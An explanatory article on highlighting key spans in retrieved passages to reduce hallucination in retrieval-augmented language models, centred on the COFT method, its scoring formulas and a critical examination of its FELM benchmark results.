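# Highlighting key spans in retrieved context to reduce hallucination in language model answers

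## Why models invent facts when the answer is in front of them

Highlighting is a family of methods for reducing hallucination when a large language model answers from supplied documents. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the documents. In highlighting, a selector, which may be an algorithm or a second model, picks out the key paragraphs, sentences or single words in the documents. The system then either marks these spans in place or gives the model only the spans.

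In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages that resemble the user's question and puts the best matches into a model's input next to the question. These passages are the retrieved context, and the model that reads them and writes the answer is the answering model. Without retrieval, a model has to answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a user asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". One of the retrieved passages might report that the executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write the song for the film's soundtrack, which should be enough to answer the question.

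Models do not always answer correctly when the answer is in their input. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, a passage that correctly named the film in which a song first appeared. After it they placed a machine-written passage that mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception about the song's first appearance. The model answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

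### Two senses of hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers two easily confused faults. A statement may be false, or the supplied text may fail to support it. The *Smokey* answer has both faults, but each can occur alone. If no passage had mentioned the film and the model had still produced *Honeysuckle Rose* from its training, the answer would have been true but unsupported. If a model repeats an error from a retrieved page, its answer is false even though the text supports it.

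Which sense of "hallucination" matters depends on the use. A firm whose chatbot must stick to the firm's own policy documents cares mostly about whether those documents support the answers. *Coarse-to-Fine Highlighting* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known highlighting method, COFT, uses the word in the sense of falsehood, for plausible but incorrect factual information.

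Most of the experiments in this section measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, and do not count hallucinations directly. A wrong answer may be an invention, but it may also be an arithmetic mistake or a refusal to answer. A fall in accuracy therefore identifies conditions in which hallucination is likely, but does not measure how often it happened.

### Distraction and position

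Two papers from 2023 established the failures that highlighting targets. One of them, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), took 100 school maths problems that models could already solve and added to each an irrelevant sentence that left the correct answer unchanged. For example, a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire had a sentence added about the age of Claire's father. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Adding a note to the prompt that the model could ignore irrelevant information raised the second figure to 77.8%, a modest gain made with the distracting sentence still in place.

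*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measures how a model's accuracy changes as the useful passage moves through the input. Each question came with a set of Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which held the answer. The others were distractors, the passages a search engine ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when the useful passage came first and 53.8% when it came tenth. Accuracy partly recovered when the passage came last, so a plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped. The same model scored 56.1% with no passages, so retrieving the right passage but placing it in the middle gave slightly worse results than retrieving nothing.

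Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, argue that the curve arises because training data demand both long-range and short-range recall, and that the model does not lose the information in between. If they are right, the fact has reached the model but the model has difficulty using it, and a highlight could help with that.

### How far newer models still fail

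The position effect has shrunk a great deal, at least for simple look-up. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage design on newer models in four languages. For GPT-5.2 in English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The gap was larger for small models, with Qwen3-1.7B varying by 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Position had less effect when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

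However, this comparison makes the newer models look somewhat better than they are. Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with passages drawn at random from the same dataset, while Liu and colleagues had used search results. When Liu and colleagues also tried random passages, every model's accuracy rose, since a passage on the right subject stands out among unrelated ones. A working retrieval system selects passages that resemble the question, so the right one does not stand out in this way.

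The kind of surrounding text also had the largest effect in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed a maths problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models scored within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. When it was unanswered questions, all four scored lower in the middle than at the end, by 16 to 56 points depending on model and length. This may not be strictly a position effect. In a prompt full of open questions, it may be unclear which one to answer, and the researchers acknowledge that interference from question-like text might also describe the result. Each condition also had only 50 problems. Still, filler made of ordinary encyclopaedia and news prose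 did almost no harm at 8,000 tokens to the five older models tested with it.

Position may also matter less when the retrieved context contains many distractors. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites 2025 work by Cuconasu and colleagues, which found the effect of position marginal in practical RAG settings. A favoured position at the edge of the context helps a distractor as much as it helps the right passage, so the two effects roughly cancel.

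Distraction has held up much better as a problem. Amiraz and colleagues put a number on it. They show a model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, with the instruction to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage holds no answer, and define the passage's distracting effect as

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*),

the probability that the model answers anyway. Passages above 0.8 count as hard distractors, those below 0.2 as weak ones. They then placed one hard distractor beside the passage that did contain the answer. Accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 11 points in seven open models. Size gave only partial protection: Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, went from 81.1% to 75.2%.

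Better search does not solve this problem and may make it worse. When the same team added a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the search results by relevance, the irrelevant passages near the top of the list became more distracting on average. The irrelevant passages that get through a stricter filter are the ones that look most like an answer.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops, after adding different kinds of irrelevant material to eleven existing tests. On one of these, MultihopRAG, whose questions require joining facts from two or more passages, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 84.0 with clean input, 81.0 with a random document added, and 33.0 with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. But gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0 to 72.4 on the same test, and Gemini-2.5-Pro lost less than two points on SealQA, another of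 the retrieval tests. Purpose-written distractors are also probably more misleading than what a search engine typically returns. Still, the contrast between random and look-alike text matches what Amiraz and colleagues found with a quite different method, and *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were still sensitive to irrelevant context in a controlled successor to the school-maths experiment.

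Longer reasoning evened out the position effect, but it may not help here. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy inputs fell as models spent more tokens on reasoning.

So in late 2026, the main reason to highlight key spans is that models confuse the answer with similar text. The answer's position in the context is a further reason for small models and for inputs with many competing questions. A large model searching random passages for one plain fact makes few errors for highlighting to fix.

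### Marking and extraction

If irrelevant text causes the errors, supplying less of it should help, but a system has to guess which text to cut. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 88.3% accuracy when given only the right passage, an ideal case that requires already knowing which passage that is. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50 improved its accuracy by only about 1.5%. Cutting too much also causes problems. According to Lv and colleagues, a model may misread a few retrieved sentences without their surrounding context, while whole documents keep that context but bury the key fact.

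There are two ways of acting on the choice of a key span, and a short passage shows the difference. Here is a version of the text about the song:

> "On the Road Again" is about life on tour. The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write it for the film's soundtrack. It topped the country chart in November 1980.

Suppose the selector picks the second sentence. Marking leaves the full text in place and puts symbols or tags around the choice. COFT, for instance, uses the pairs of asterisks that produce bold type in many web formats:

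> "On the Road Again" is about life on tour. \*\*The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write it for the film's soundtrack.\*\* It topped the country chart in November 1980.

Extraction passes on the selected span and deletes the rest:

> The executive producer of *Honeysuckle Rose* asked Willie Nelson to write it for the film's soundtrack.

The extracted version is about half the length and contains the answer, but "it" no longer refers to anything. The answering model would probably guess correctly if the context covered only one song. But with passages about several Nelson songs, each cut down in the same way, it could not tell which film went with which song.

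Extraction removes distractors and reduces the compute needed to process the input, but if the selector leaves out a needed fact, the answering model never sees it. Marking keeps unmarked facts available, but it also keeps the distractors, so it helps only if the marks change how the answering model uses the text. In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried both with the same selector. They found that extraction helped when the task was to recommend products from long, noisy user histories but hurt on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions where the connecting text matters.

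### How the experiments score an answer

Researchers compare such designs using a few standard measures. One is exact match, which gives a score of 0 unless the model's answer is identical to the reference answer. If the reference is "Honeysuckle Rose" and the model writes "1980 film Honeysuckle Rose", the score is 0, although any human reader would accept the answer.

F1 is more lenient. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the reference, with recall, the share of the reference words that the model produced. Two of the model's four words are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. The model produced both reference words, so recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Amiraz et al. and Liu et al. use an even looser rule. They count an answer as correct if the reference appears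 anywhere inside it, so the same answer scores 1. Scores from studies that use different rules are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions.

Some hallucination tests instead use F1 to measure how well a model detects false statements in a text it is given, which is different from how often it writes false statements itself. For example, if a text contains six false statements and the model flags four statements, three of them correctly, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and F1 is 0.6.

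### When retrieval misses the fact

All of these scores can mislead when the context lacks the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the supplied passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained on all 147 attempts, so it scored zero on accuracy but never hallucinated. Ordinary retrieval sometimes caused the same problem. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" with no context but "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant passage.

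Models without such a strict instruction may still answer, but less well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that related documents that lacked the answer cut scores by 30–40% compared with providing no documents. Training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

Highlighting could not have helped either model, because it only marks text in documents the search has already returned and so cannot supply a fact the search missed. When no passage contains the answer, a selector that must still choose a span will draw attention to a distractor.

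## Choosing key words with a knowledge graph and word statistics

COFT, which Lv and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, uses off-the-shelf tools, without any training, to find the words that matter for a given question. First, the recaller lists names and noun phrases that might bear on the question. The scorer then gives each of them a weight. Finally, the selector puts marks around the candidates with the highest weights, or around the sentences or paragraphs that contain them.

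### Listing the candidates

The recaller begins with the question alone. It uses spaCy, a language-processing library, to find named entities such as people, places and organisations, and another library, NLTK, to find important nouns that are not names. In Lv and colleagues' example, the question is which country or city has the most nuclear power plants, and the recaller picks out "country", "city" and "nuclear power plants".

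None of these is the answer, and an answer rarely appears in its own question. The recaller therefore looks up each entity in Wikidata, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between entities), and adds its one-hop neighbours, the entities one link away. It then drops any candidate that does not occur in the retrieved context. In the example, the neighbours include "United States" and "France", and the recaller keeps "United States" but drops "France" because the context never mentions it.

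A knowledge graph can help avoid highlighting some of the look-alike text that misleads models most, which word statistics alone could not do. Take the question of which film features "On the Road Again". If Wikidata links the song to Willie Nelson and to *Honeysuckle Rose*, both become candidates for highlighting. *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the film in the misleading passage, becomes one only if Wikidata also links the song to it.

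However, it can only do so for things Wikidata covers. A firm's internal documents probably contain many product and project names with no Wikidata entry. For these, the recaller has little more than the question's own words.

Lv and colleagues stop at one hop to limit noise. A celebrity's immediate neighbours include family, nationality and workplace, which are often relevant, but a second hop can bring in many irrelevant entities. When they tried two hops with marks on single words and phrases, GPT-4 scored higher than with one hop in all three subject areas of their main test, while Vicuna-33B, an open model, scored slightly lower in all three.

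### Scoring by surprise

The scorer relies mainly on self-information, a measure of how surprising an event is that dates from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The self-information of the token that actually comes next is

*I*(token) = −log₂ *P*(token | question, preceding text).

A token with a probability of 1/4 carries 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/4,096 carries 12 bits. COFT gets these probabilities from Llama 7B, a small open model that processes the question first and then the context. Many names have several tokens, so the scorer adds up the bits of each token. This favours long names, since an extra token can only add to the sum.

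Other researchers had already used self-information to choose which text to keep, and deleted the rest. *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs* proposed this method, called Selective Context, in April 2023, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested it more fully in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a language model can fill in text it can easily predict, so a system can cut that text to save memory and time. Selective Context ranks the phrases of a text by self-information and keeps those above a chosen percentile.

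Selective Context beat random deletion, though not always by much. Li and colleagues compared answers from the shortened text with answers from the full text, using ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. With half the content removed, Selective Context scored 0.64 and random deletion 0.58. With 80% removed, the scores were 0.46 and 0.45. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) still includes the method among eight compression methods for comparison.

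COFT uses the same measure but scores only the entities that the recaller has listed, gives the scoring model the question, and deletes nothing.

### Adding rarity

The scorer also uses a word-count formula, TF-ISF, which adapts a standard tool of search engines. That tool, TF-IDF, gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. Lv and colleagues apply the idea to sentences:

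TF-ISF = (count in sentence / words in sentence) × log₂(words in context / (count in context + 1)).

The letters stand for "term frequency–inverse sentence frequency", although the formula never counts sentences. It compares the entity's occurrences with the number of words in the whole context. The scorer then multiplies the two measures:

weight = TF-ISF × self-information.

Suppose "Honeysuckle Rose" occurs once in a 20-word sentence and 4 times in a 200-word context, and Llama 7B finds it fairly surprising, at 12 bits. Then

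TF-ISF = 1/20 × log₂(200/5) = 0.266, and the weight is 0.266 × 12 ≈ 3.2.

The word "song" is also a candidate, because the question contains it. Suppose it too occurs once in a 20-word sentence, but 9 times in the context, and carries only 2 bits. Then

TF-ISF = 1/20 × log₂(200/10) = 0.216, and the weight is 0.216 × 2 ≈ 0.43.

"Honeysuckle Rose" therefore scores more than seven times as high as "song". Almost all of that gap comes from self-information, which differs sixfold. TF-ISF differs by less than a quarter because the logarithm shrinks differences in count. Even if "song" occurred just once in the context, its TF-ISF would rise by only about half.

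Sentence length has a larger effect. If "Honeysuckle Rose" were in a 10-word sentence, its TF-ISF would double to 0.53 and its weight to 6.4. Entities in a short heading or caption can therefore get a high weight even when the text contains very little information.

Lv and colleagues also write a single weight for each entity, without explaining how they combine its occurrences. Both factors in the weight change from one occurrence to the next, since sentences differ in length and a name is less surprising the second time it appears.

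Multiplying is one way to combine the two measures, and Lv and colleagues leave others to future work. *CompactPrompt* (2025), a later method for shortening prompts, also combines a frequency score with a model's self-information, but takes its frequencies from a large outside collection of text. When the two scores are close, it averages them. When they differ a lot, it uses the model's score, which takes the word's context into account. Because COFT multiplies its two measures, a low value on either one lowers the weight.

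### Deciding how much to mark

COFT's selector ranks the candidates by weight and marks the top share. For a sentence or paragraph, it adds up the weights of the candidates inside. The share, τ, varies from text to text:

τ = 0.5 × (normalised length + normalised informativeness).

Lv and colleagues reason that a longer and more informative text needs more highlights. In their tests, adjusting the amount of highlighting this way worked better overall than highlighting any fixed share of the text. They use min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest value in a set of texts and divides by the range, so the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

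For example, suppose the contexts in a set run from 100 to 500 words. A 200-word context then has a normalised length of (200 − 100) / (500 − 100) = 0.25. If its normalised informativeness is 0.35, τ is 0.30, and with ten candidates the selector marks three:

> \*\*On the Road Again\*\* is about life on tour. The executive producer of \*\*Honeysuckle Rose\*\* asked \*\*Willie Nelson\*\* to write it for the film's soundtrack.

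However, this share depends on the other texts in the set, so it can change even if the text and the question stay the same. Adding a single context of 2,100 words lowers the normalised length of the same 200-word text to 0.05. If its informativeness shrinks in proportion, to 0.07, τ is 0.06, which is less than one candidate in ten.

The ranking has no effect when τ is 0 or 1. A text that is both the shortest and the least informative in its set gets a τ of 0, so the selector marks nothing. A text that is both the longest and the most informative gets a τ of 1, so the selector marks every candidate. If informativeness means total self-information, it grows with length, so the shortest text will often also be the least informative, and the longest the most informative.

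The formula would also divide by zero in a chatbot that receives one question at a time, because with only one text the smallest and largest values are the same. The developers would have to fix these values in advance, using earlier texts. Selective Context avoids the problem by setting its percentile within each text.

### Surprising is not the same as relevant

A more basic doubt is whether self-information suits this task. COFT puts the question before the context so that the scores depend on the question. But a model that has just read the question finds related words easier to predict, which gives those words lower self-information. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) considered this arrangement for their compression method, *LongLLMLingua*, and rejected it for that reason.

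Their alternative looks at the change the question makes. It uses perplexity, which for a single token is 2 raised to the power of its self-information, and scores each token as

*s* = perplexity(token | preceding text) − perplexity(token | question, preceding text).

Suppose that the film title "Honeysuckle Rose" carries 16 bits without the question and 12 with it. The context also names the song's record label, which carries 14 bits either way. COFT's self-information ranks the label first, at 14 bits to 12. The contrastive score ranks the film first, at 4 bits to 0, because the question made the film title more predictable but did not affect the label. Jiang and colleagues plotted both kinds of score for a set of retrieved documents. High plain perplexity scores were scattered almost at random, while high contrastive scores clustered near the document with the answer.

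LongLLMLingua also tested Selective Context, which chooses text only by how surprising it is. On the 20-passage test, with the answer in the tenth passage, Selective Context removed about half of the text, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 33.8%, well below its score with no passages. With LongLLMLingua's own selection, accuracy was 70.8% at a similar length.

This is strong evidence against using surprise alone to choose key words, but it does not test COFT. Selective Context does not use the question, and it deletes the text it does not select. COFT keeps the text, and its recaller removes surprising words with no link to the question from the candidates before the scorer ranks them. In the nuclear-plant example, low scores for the question's own words may even help, because "nuclear power plants" is only the topic, while "United States" could be the answer.

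Selecting words by surprise can also miss the facts that matter most. In *The Perplexity Paradox*, Johnson (2026) examined which tokens a perplexity-based compressor kept or removed. Numbers in maths problems had about 0.79 times the perplexity of the surrounding text, because they appear where a reader expects a number. The compressor therefore tended to remove them, although the problems could not be solved without them. The sample was only 723 tokens, but the explanation plausibly applies to any text in which the answer is a number.

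While building Selective Context, Li and colleagues noticed that models tend to give later words lower self-information, so they scored each sentence separately. COFT's formula instead conditions on all the preceding text, so an entity near the end of a long context probably scores lower than the same entity near the start, whatever its importance.

### Evidence the recaller cannot reach

The scorer can only rank what the recaller has found. Suppose a user asks when "On the Road Again" reached number one, and the context includes the sentence "It topped the country chart in November 1980." This sentence doesn't name the song and may well contain none of the song's neighbours in Wikidata. If so, it gets a weight of zero, and COFT highlights other sentences that name the song or the singer. The answer is still in the text, since COFT deletes nothing, but the highlighting directs the model away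 from it.

Lv and colleagues' examples of highlighted text have a milder form of this problem. In one, the model has to judge statements about whether any US president was shorter than five feet. The highlights cover "United States", "James Madison", "feet" and "inches", but not "shortest" or the numbers that give Madison's height.

Another example asks when a television show starring the wrestlers The Miz and Maryse starts. COFT marks "Miz", "Maryse" and "show" but not the answer, "2018". It also marks Maryse's name in sentences about her clothing line and the end of her wrestling contract. The sentence with the date still has three marks, more than any other, so a model that reads the words near the marks could find the answer. Most of the marked words come from the question. They were evidently marked despite their low self-information because the list had few other candidates.

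In a third example, the candidates are ordinary words. The question is what a reader can infer from an article about youth and money, and one of the answer options mentions other "parts of the world". COFT matches words by form regardless of their sense, so it marks "parts" in a phrase about parts of the body and "world" in "a world of opportunity".

### Running time and smaller scorers

COFT adds little running time. Lv and colleagues report that it takes on average 12% longer than the plain model without retrieval, and most of the extra time comes from the retrieved text. ChatGPT took 3.86 seconds per sample alone, 4.45 with retrieved text and 4.50 with COFT. For GPT-4, the times were 5.14, 5.74 and 5.81 seconds. Highlighting therefore added 0.05 to 0.07 seconds, or a little over 1%.

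These conditions are favourable because the texts were short, averaging under 500 words even in the subject area with the longest ones, and the researchers had four A100s, which are fast data-centre graphics processors. Speed also depends on how a system computes self-information. Jiang and colleagues found that Selective Context raised the total time per question from 4.1 to 7.4 seconds, despite halving the text, because it scored units one at a time. COFT's scores depend on the question, so the scorer has to process the same document again for every new question.

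A smaller scoring model would need less compute. Lv and colleagues replaced Llama 7B with four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, compared with Llama's 7 billion. The table gives F1 for spotting false statements in a supplied answer, with word-level marks, averaged over three subject areas.

| Scoring model | Vicuna-33B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
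| GPT-2 small (124 million) | 69.1 | 77.2 | no usable figure |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | 69.5 | 75.2 | 81.8 |
| GPT-2 large (744 million) | 69.6 | 77.4 | 84.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 70.5 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 7B | 70.9 | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The missing figure is left out because the published GPT-4 scores for the smallest GPT-2 are identical to ChatGPT's in every digit, which looks like a copying error. Otherwise, the choice of scorer makes little difference, except that Llama 7B is clearly better with ChatGPT, by 5 to 7 points. With GPT-4, the two largest GPT-2 models score slightly higher than Llama 7B. Each subject area had fewer than 200 samples, so gaps of a point or two may be chance.

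This may be because the scorer needs only a rough ranking of a short list. If so, using a better language model as the scorer would help little, and a larger gain would have to come from a selector that learns what counts as evidence. Such a selector need not be slow. The 4-billion-parameter selector that Li and colleagues trained in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* took roughly 1.3% to 2.9% of the total running time.

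## What the main hallucination test of highlighting measured

COFT's best-known result is on FELM, which Lv and colleagues call a knowledge hallucination benchmark. COFT scored on average 32.1 points of F1 above the best competing method. On FELM, the model being tested looks for mistakes in answers that ChatGPT wrote earlier and does not write answers itself. The result therefore does not show that models using COFT invented fewer facts.

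### Checking a finished answer

For *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions in five areas and cut them into segments of roughly a sentence each. Two expert annotators labelled every segment correct or wrong. For example, when asked for the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science, ChatGPT named Barbara Liskov and gave the year as 1968. The annotators labelled this wrong because Mary Kenneth Keller earned hers in 1965. The two annotators agreed on about 91% of segments and settled the rest with a reviewer. They also recorded links to web pages that support or contradict the segments.

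Lv and colleagues used the three areas that have such links: world knowledge, science and technology, and writing and recommendation. The model receives the question, the segments of ChatGPT's answer and a reference text, and returns a list of verdicts. Answering the question about short US presidents, ChatGPT wrote that several were under five feet tall and that James Madison was 5 feet 4 inches. The correct output is [False, True]. COFT marks the reference text and leaves ChatGPT's answer unchanged.

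A high score therefore means that a model is good at catching mistakes. This is useful because a second model could check a chatbot's answers before anyone reads them. But a model might well spot false sentences when given the right page and still write false sentences of its own. *VeriFact* (2025) tests models' own writing by having twelve models write long answers, splitting each answer into separate facts, and reporting the share of those facts that are correct. Lv and colleagues did not run a test like this with and without highlighting, so their FELM scores don't measure how much fabrication COFT prevents.

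FELM is also an odd choice for testing a remedy for long contexts, because its reference texts are short. They average 486 words in world knowledge, 194 in science and technology, and 142 in writing and recommendation. They come from pages that the annotators used to check the answers, so the annotators have already done most of the searching. A few of the labelled errors are also not false statements. For example, when a user asked for online Python courses, ChatGPT listed a book, which the annotators counted as an error of relevance. Highlighting a reference text would probably not help a model notice that error.

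### The scores

The table gives F1 scores when single words and phrases are marked, with the best score of any competing method in brackets. All three models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | World knowledge | Science and technology | Writing and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 64.4 (55.9) | 70.9 (59.3) | 77.3 (64.0) |
| ChatGPT | 81.6 (25.2) | 84.4 (20.0) | 81.1 (31.4) |
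| GPT-4 | 87.3 (53.6) | 77.9 (66.7) | 84.7 (68.8) |

The competing methods include ordinary retrieval, step-by-step reasoning, and two more elaborate methods. In chain-of-verification, the model drafts a response, then writes and answers questions to check it. In chain-of-note, the model writes notes on each retrieved document before it responds.

COFT leads in all nine cases, by an average of 57 points with ChatGPT but only 16 points with the other two models. The headline figure of 32.1 points uses whichever of word, sentence or paragraph highlighting did best in each case. With word highlighting throughout, the average lead is 29.4 points.

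ChatGPT's lead is so large partly because it started so low. Chen and colleagues count 147 of the 532 world-knowledge segments as wrong. With ordinary retrieval, ChatGPT flagged about 83 segments, 29 of them correctly, which gives the F1 of 25.2. Flagging every segment would have given an F1 of 43. Chen and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on wrong segments and on correct ones, so random guessing scores 50. ChatGPT scored 52.9 with the reference text and GPT-4 scored 68.2. They suggest that ChatGPT did badly because it had written the errors itself.

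With COFT, ChatGPT's recall was 77.9% and its precision 85.5%. On a set with 147 errors, it would find about 115 of them and raise about 20 false alarms. The improvement seems large for a change that only adds a few pairs of asterisks to the context.

### What caused the gain

Lv and colleagues tested several variants of COFT that help to answer this. The table shows F1 in world knowledge.

| What the model received | Vicuna-33B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
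|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 48.7 | 25.2 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary retrieval plus a request to focus on relevant content | 47.2 | 25.7 | 53.9 |
| Marks on random words | 35.8 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| Marks on a random choice of the recaller's candidates | 57.3 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| Marks on all the recaller's candidates | 52.2 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Full COFT | 64.4 | 81.6 | 87.3 |

For the third row, Lv and colleagues marked as many words as COFT would have, but picked them at random. ChatGPT still scored more than twice as high as with ordinary retrieval. Across all models and subject areas, scores were higher with random marks than with ordinary retrieval in eight of the nine combinations. In science and technology, GPT-4 scored 71.6 with random marks, 34.7 with ordinary retrieval and 77.9 with full COFT. Lv and colleagues conclude that random highlighting does not improve results, which is true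 in comparison with full COFT but generally not in comparison with ordinary retrieval.

Random marks contain no information about the question, so something else probably raised these scores, most likely the prompt. Lv and colleagues took the scores for the ordinary-retrieval baseline from the FELM paper instead of running it themselves. In that paper, Chen and colleagues asked the model to list the numbers of the wrong segments, or to output "ALL_CORRECT" if there were none. COFT's prompt requires a separate verdict on every segment. A model that tends to overlook errors can pass a whole answer as correct under the first prompt, while the second makes it consider each segment. The model versions and the use of examples may also differ. Chen and colleagues used the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and included a worked example in the prompt, while Lv and colleagues do not give a version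 and their published template has no example.

Running COFT's prompt and reference text without the marks would settle the matter, but Lv and colleagues report no such run on FELM. The closest runs are in the second row of the table, where they added a sentence to the baseline prompts asking the model to pay close attention to the most relevant content. This hardly changed the scores, which would rule out the prompt as the explanation if those runs also asked for a verdict on every segment. Lv and colleagues do not describe the answer format, but they probably kept the old one, because the scores are so close to the copied scores.

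Random marks are a poor substitute for unmarked text as a control, because COFT's prompt tells the model to pay close attention to whatever is marked. Misplaced marks could therefore hurt its answers, which may be why Vicuna's score fell. ChatGPT might have scored higher than 52.6 on text with no marks, in which case highlighting would account for less of the gain.

Another result suggests that the prompt matters. ChatGPT still scored 69.7 when it received only the selected words from the reference text. A list such as "United States, James Madison, feet, inches" contains very little that could settle a factual question.

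*Look Twice* (2026), a later paper that applies highlighting to questions about images, includes the kind of control missing here. It compares its method with both unmarked text and fully highlighted text. Highlighting everything helped only marginally. If the same is true on FELM, the asterisks themselves did little to raise the random-mark scores, and most of the jump from 25.2 to 52.6 came from the prompt or the other differences in set-up.

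The rows below that one are more favourable to COFT, because these variants presumably share its prompt and reference text. Moving the marks from random words to a random choice of the recaller's candidates raised ChatGPT's score from 52.6 to 76.2, so it matters a great deal whether the marked words relate to the question. Part of this difference may be due to harm from misplaced marks, but the result shows that models respond to where the marks are.

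The scorer and the variable threshold seem to matter less. When COFT marked only the best candidates instead of all of them, ChatGPT gained only 3.7 points, though Vicuna gained 12.2. The knowledge graph may not be essential either, since ChatGPT scored 74.6 without the recaller. However, Lv and colleagues do not explain which words the scorer ranks in that case.

### How noisy the scores are

A difference of 3.7 points is hard to interpret. Lv and colleagues also tried marking fixed shares of the candidates, from 10% to 100%, and the scores rose and fell without any clear trend. In world knowledge, ChatGPT scored 69.8 with 20% marked, 77.5 with 30%, 66.2 with 80% and 77.9 with everything marked. In writing and recommendation, GPT-4 scored 67.8 with 20% marked, 44.2 with 30% and 69.5 with 40%, and there is no obvious reason why 30% should be so much worse than the shares on either side of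 it. In science and technology, with every candidate marked, GPT-4 scored 36.3 and ChatGPT, the weaker model, scored 82.8.

Small samples may be part of the problem. GPT-4's recall in world knowledge was 64.1% with 10% marked, 61.5% with 20% and 76.9% with 60%. These are 25/39, 24/39 and 30/39. Recall at every other fixed share except 50% is also a multiple of 1/39, but the 80.9% for full COFT is not. Lv and colleagues seem to have run the fixed shares on a smaller set with only 39 errors to find, so each error changes recall by 2.6 points.

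Full COFT beat all ten fixed-share variants in all nine combinations of model and subject area, which is unlikely to be luck alone. The variable threshold may really be better, or Lv and colleagues may have tuned the full method more carefully than its variants. They refer readers to their code for the configurations that performed best on each dataset, and don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose them.

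### Does "positive" mean right or wrong?

F1 depends on which answers count as positive. Chen and colleagues count the errors as positive. Lv and colleagues follow them in using precision, recall and F1 but never state their positive class. Their prompt also asks for "True" or "False", whereas the original prompt asked for a list of errors.

If the test had counted correct segments as positive, a program that always answered "True" would have had a precision of 72.4% (385 of 532 segments) and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 84. That is higher than ChatGPT's score with COFT and only three points below GPT-4's. The comparison with the copied baselines would then be meaningless.

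The random-mark results make it unlikely that correct segments were the positive class. When random words were marked, precision in world knowledge was 53.6% for ChatGPT and 33.1% for Vicuna. If correct segments were the positive class, blind guessing would achieve about 72%, so both models would have done much worse than chance. If errors were the positive class, guessing would achieve about 28%, and both models did better than that. Lv and colleagues therefore probably counted errors, as the original test does.

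### Figures that do not match

There are also several discrepancies in the published numbers:

- ChatGPT's score with full COFT in writing and recommendation is 81.1 in the main results and 75.2 in the comparison of COFT's components. In science and technology, it is 84.4 in one and 85.5 in the other.
- GPT-4 has two different scores for marking half the candidates in world knowledge, 80.9 and 77.9. The second comes from a row that is identical to the one for a random choice of candidates, in all three subject areas. The same duplication occurs for Vicuna.
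- Lv and colleagues list 567 segments in world knowledge, while Chen and colleagues have 532.
- Some of the copied baselines differ from the original. Ordinary retrieval with ChatGPT in science and technology scores 17.4 in the COFT paper and 9.2 in the October 2023 version of the FELM paper. Chen and colleagues revised their paper that November, which may explain it.

The choice of baselines also makes COFT look a little better. Lv and colleagues leave out a method that Chen and colleagues tried, which splits each segment into single claims and checks them one by one. With the reference text, this method raised ChatGPT's score in world knowledge from 25.2 to 33.1.

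None of these discrepancies is nearly large enough to explain a 50-point lead, but the duplicated rows and conflicting scores make the smaller differences between variants less trustworthy. An independent rerun would help, but nobody appears to have published one for FELM.

### Answering questions with and without marks

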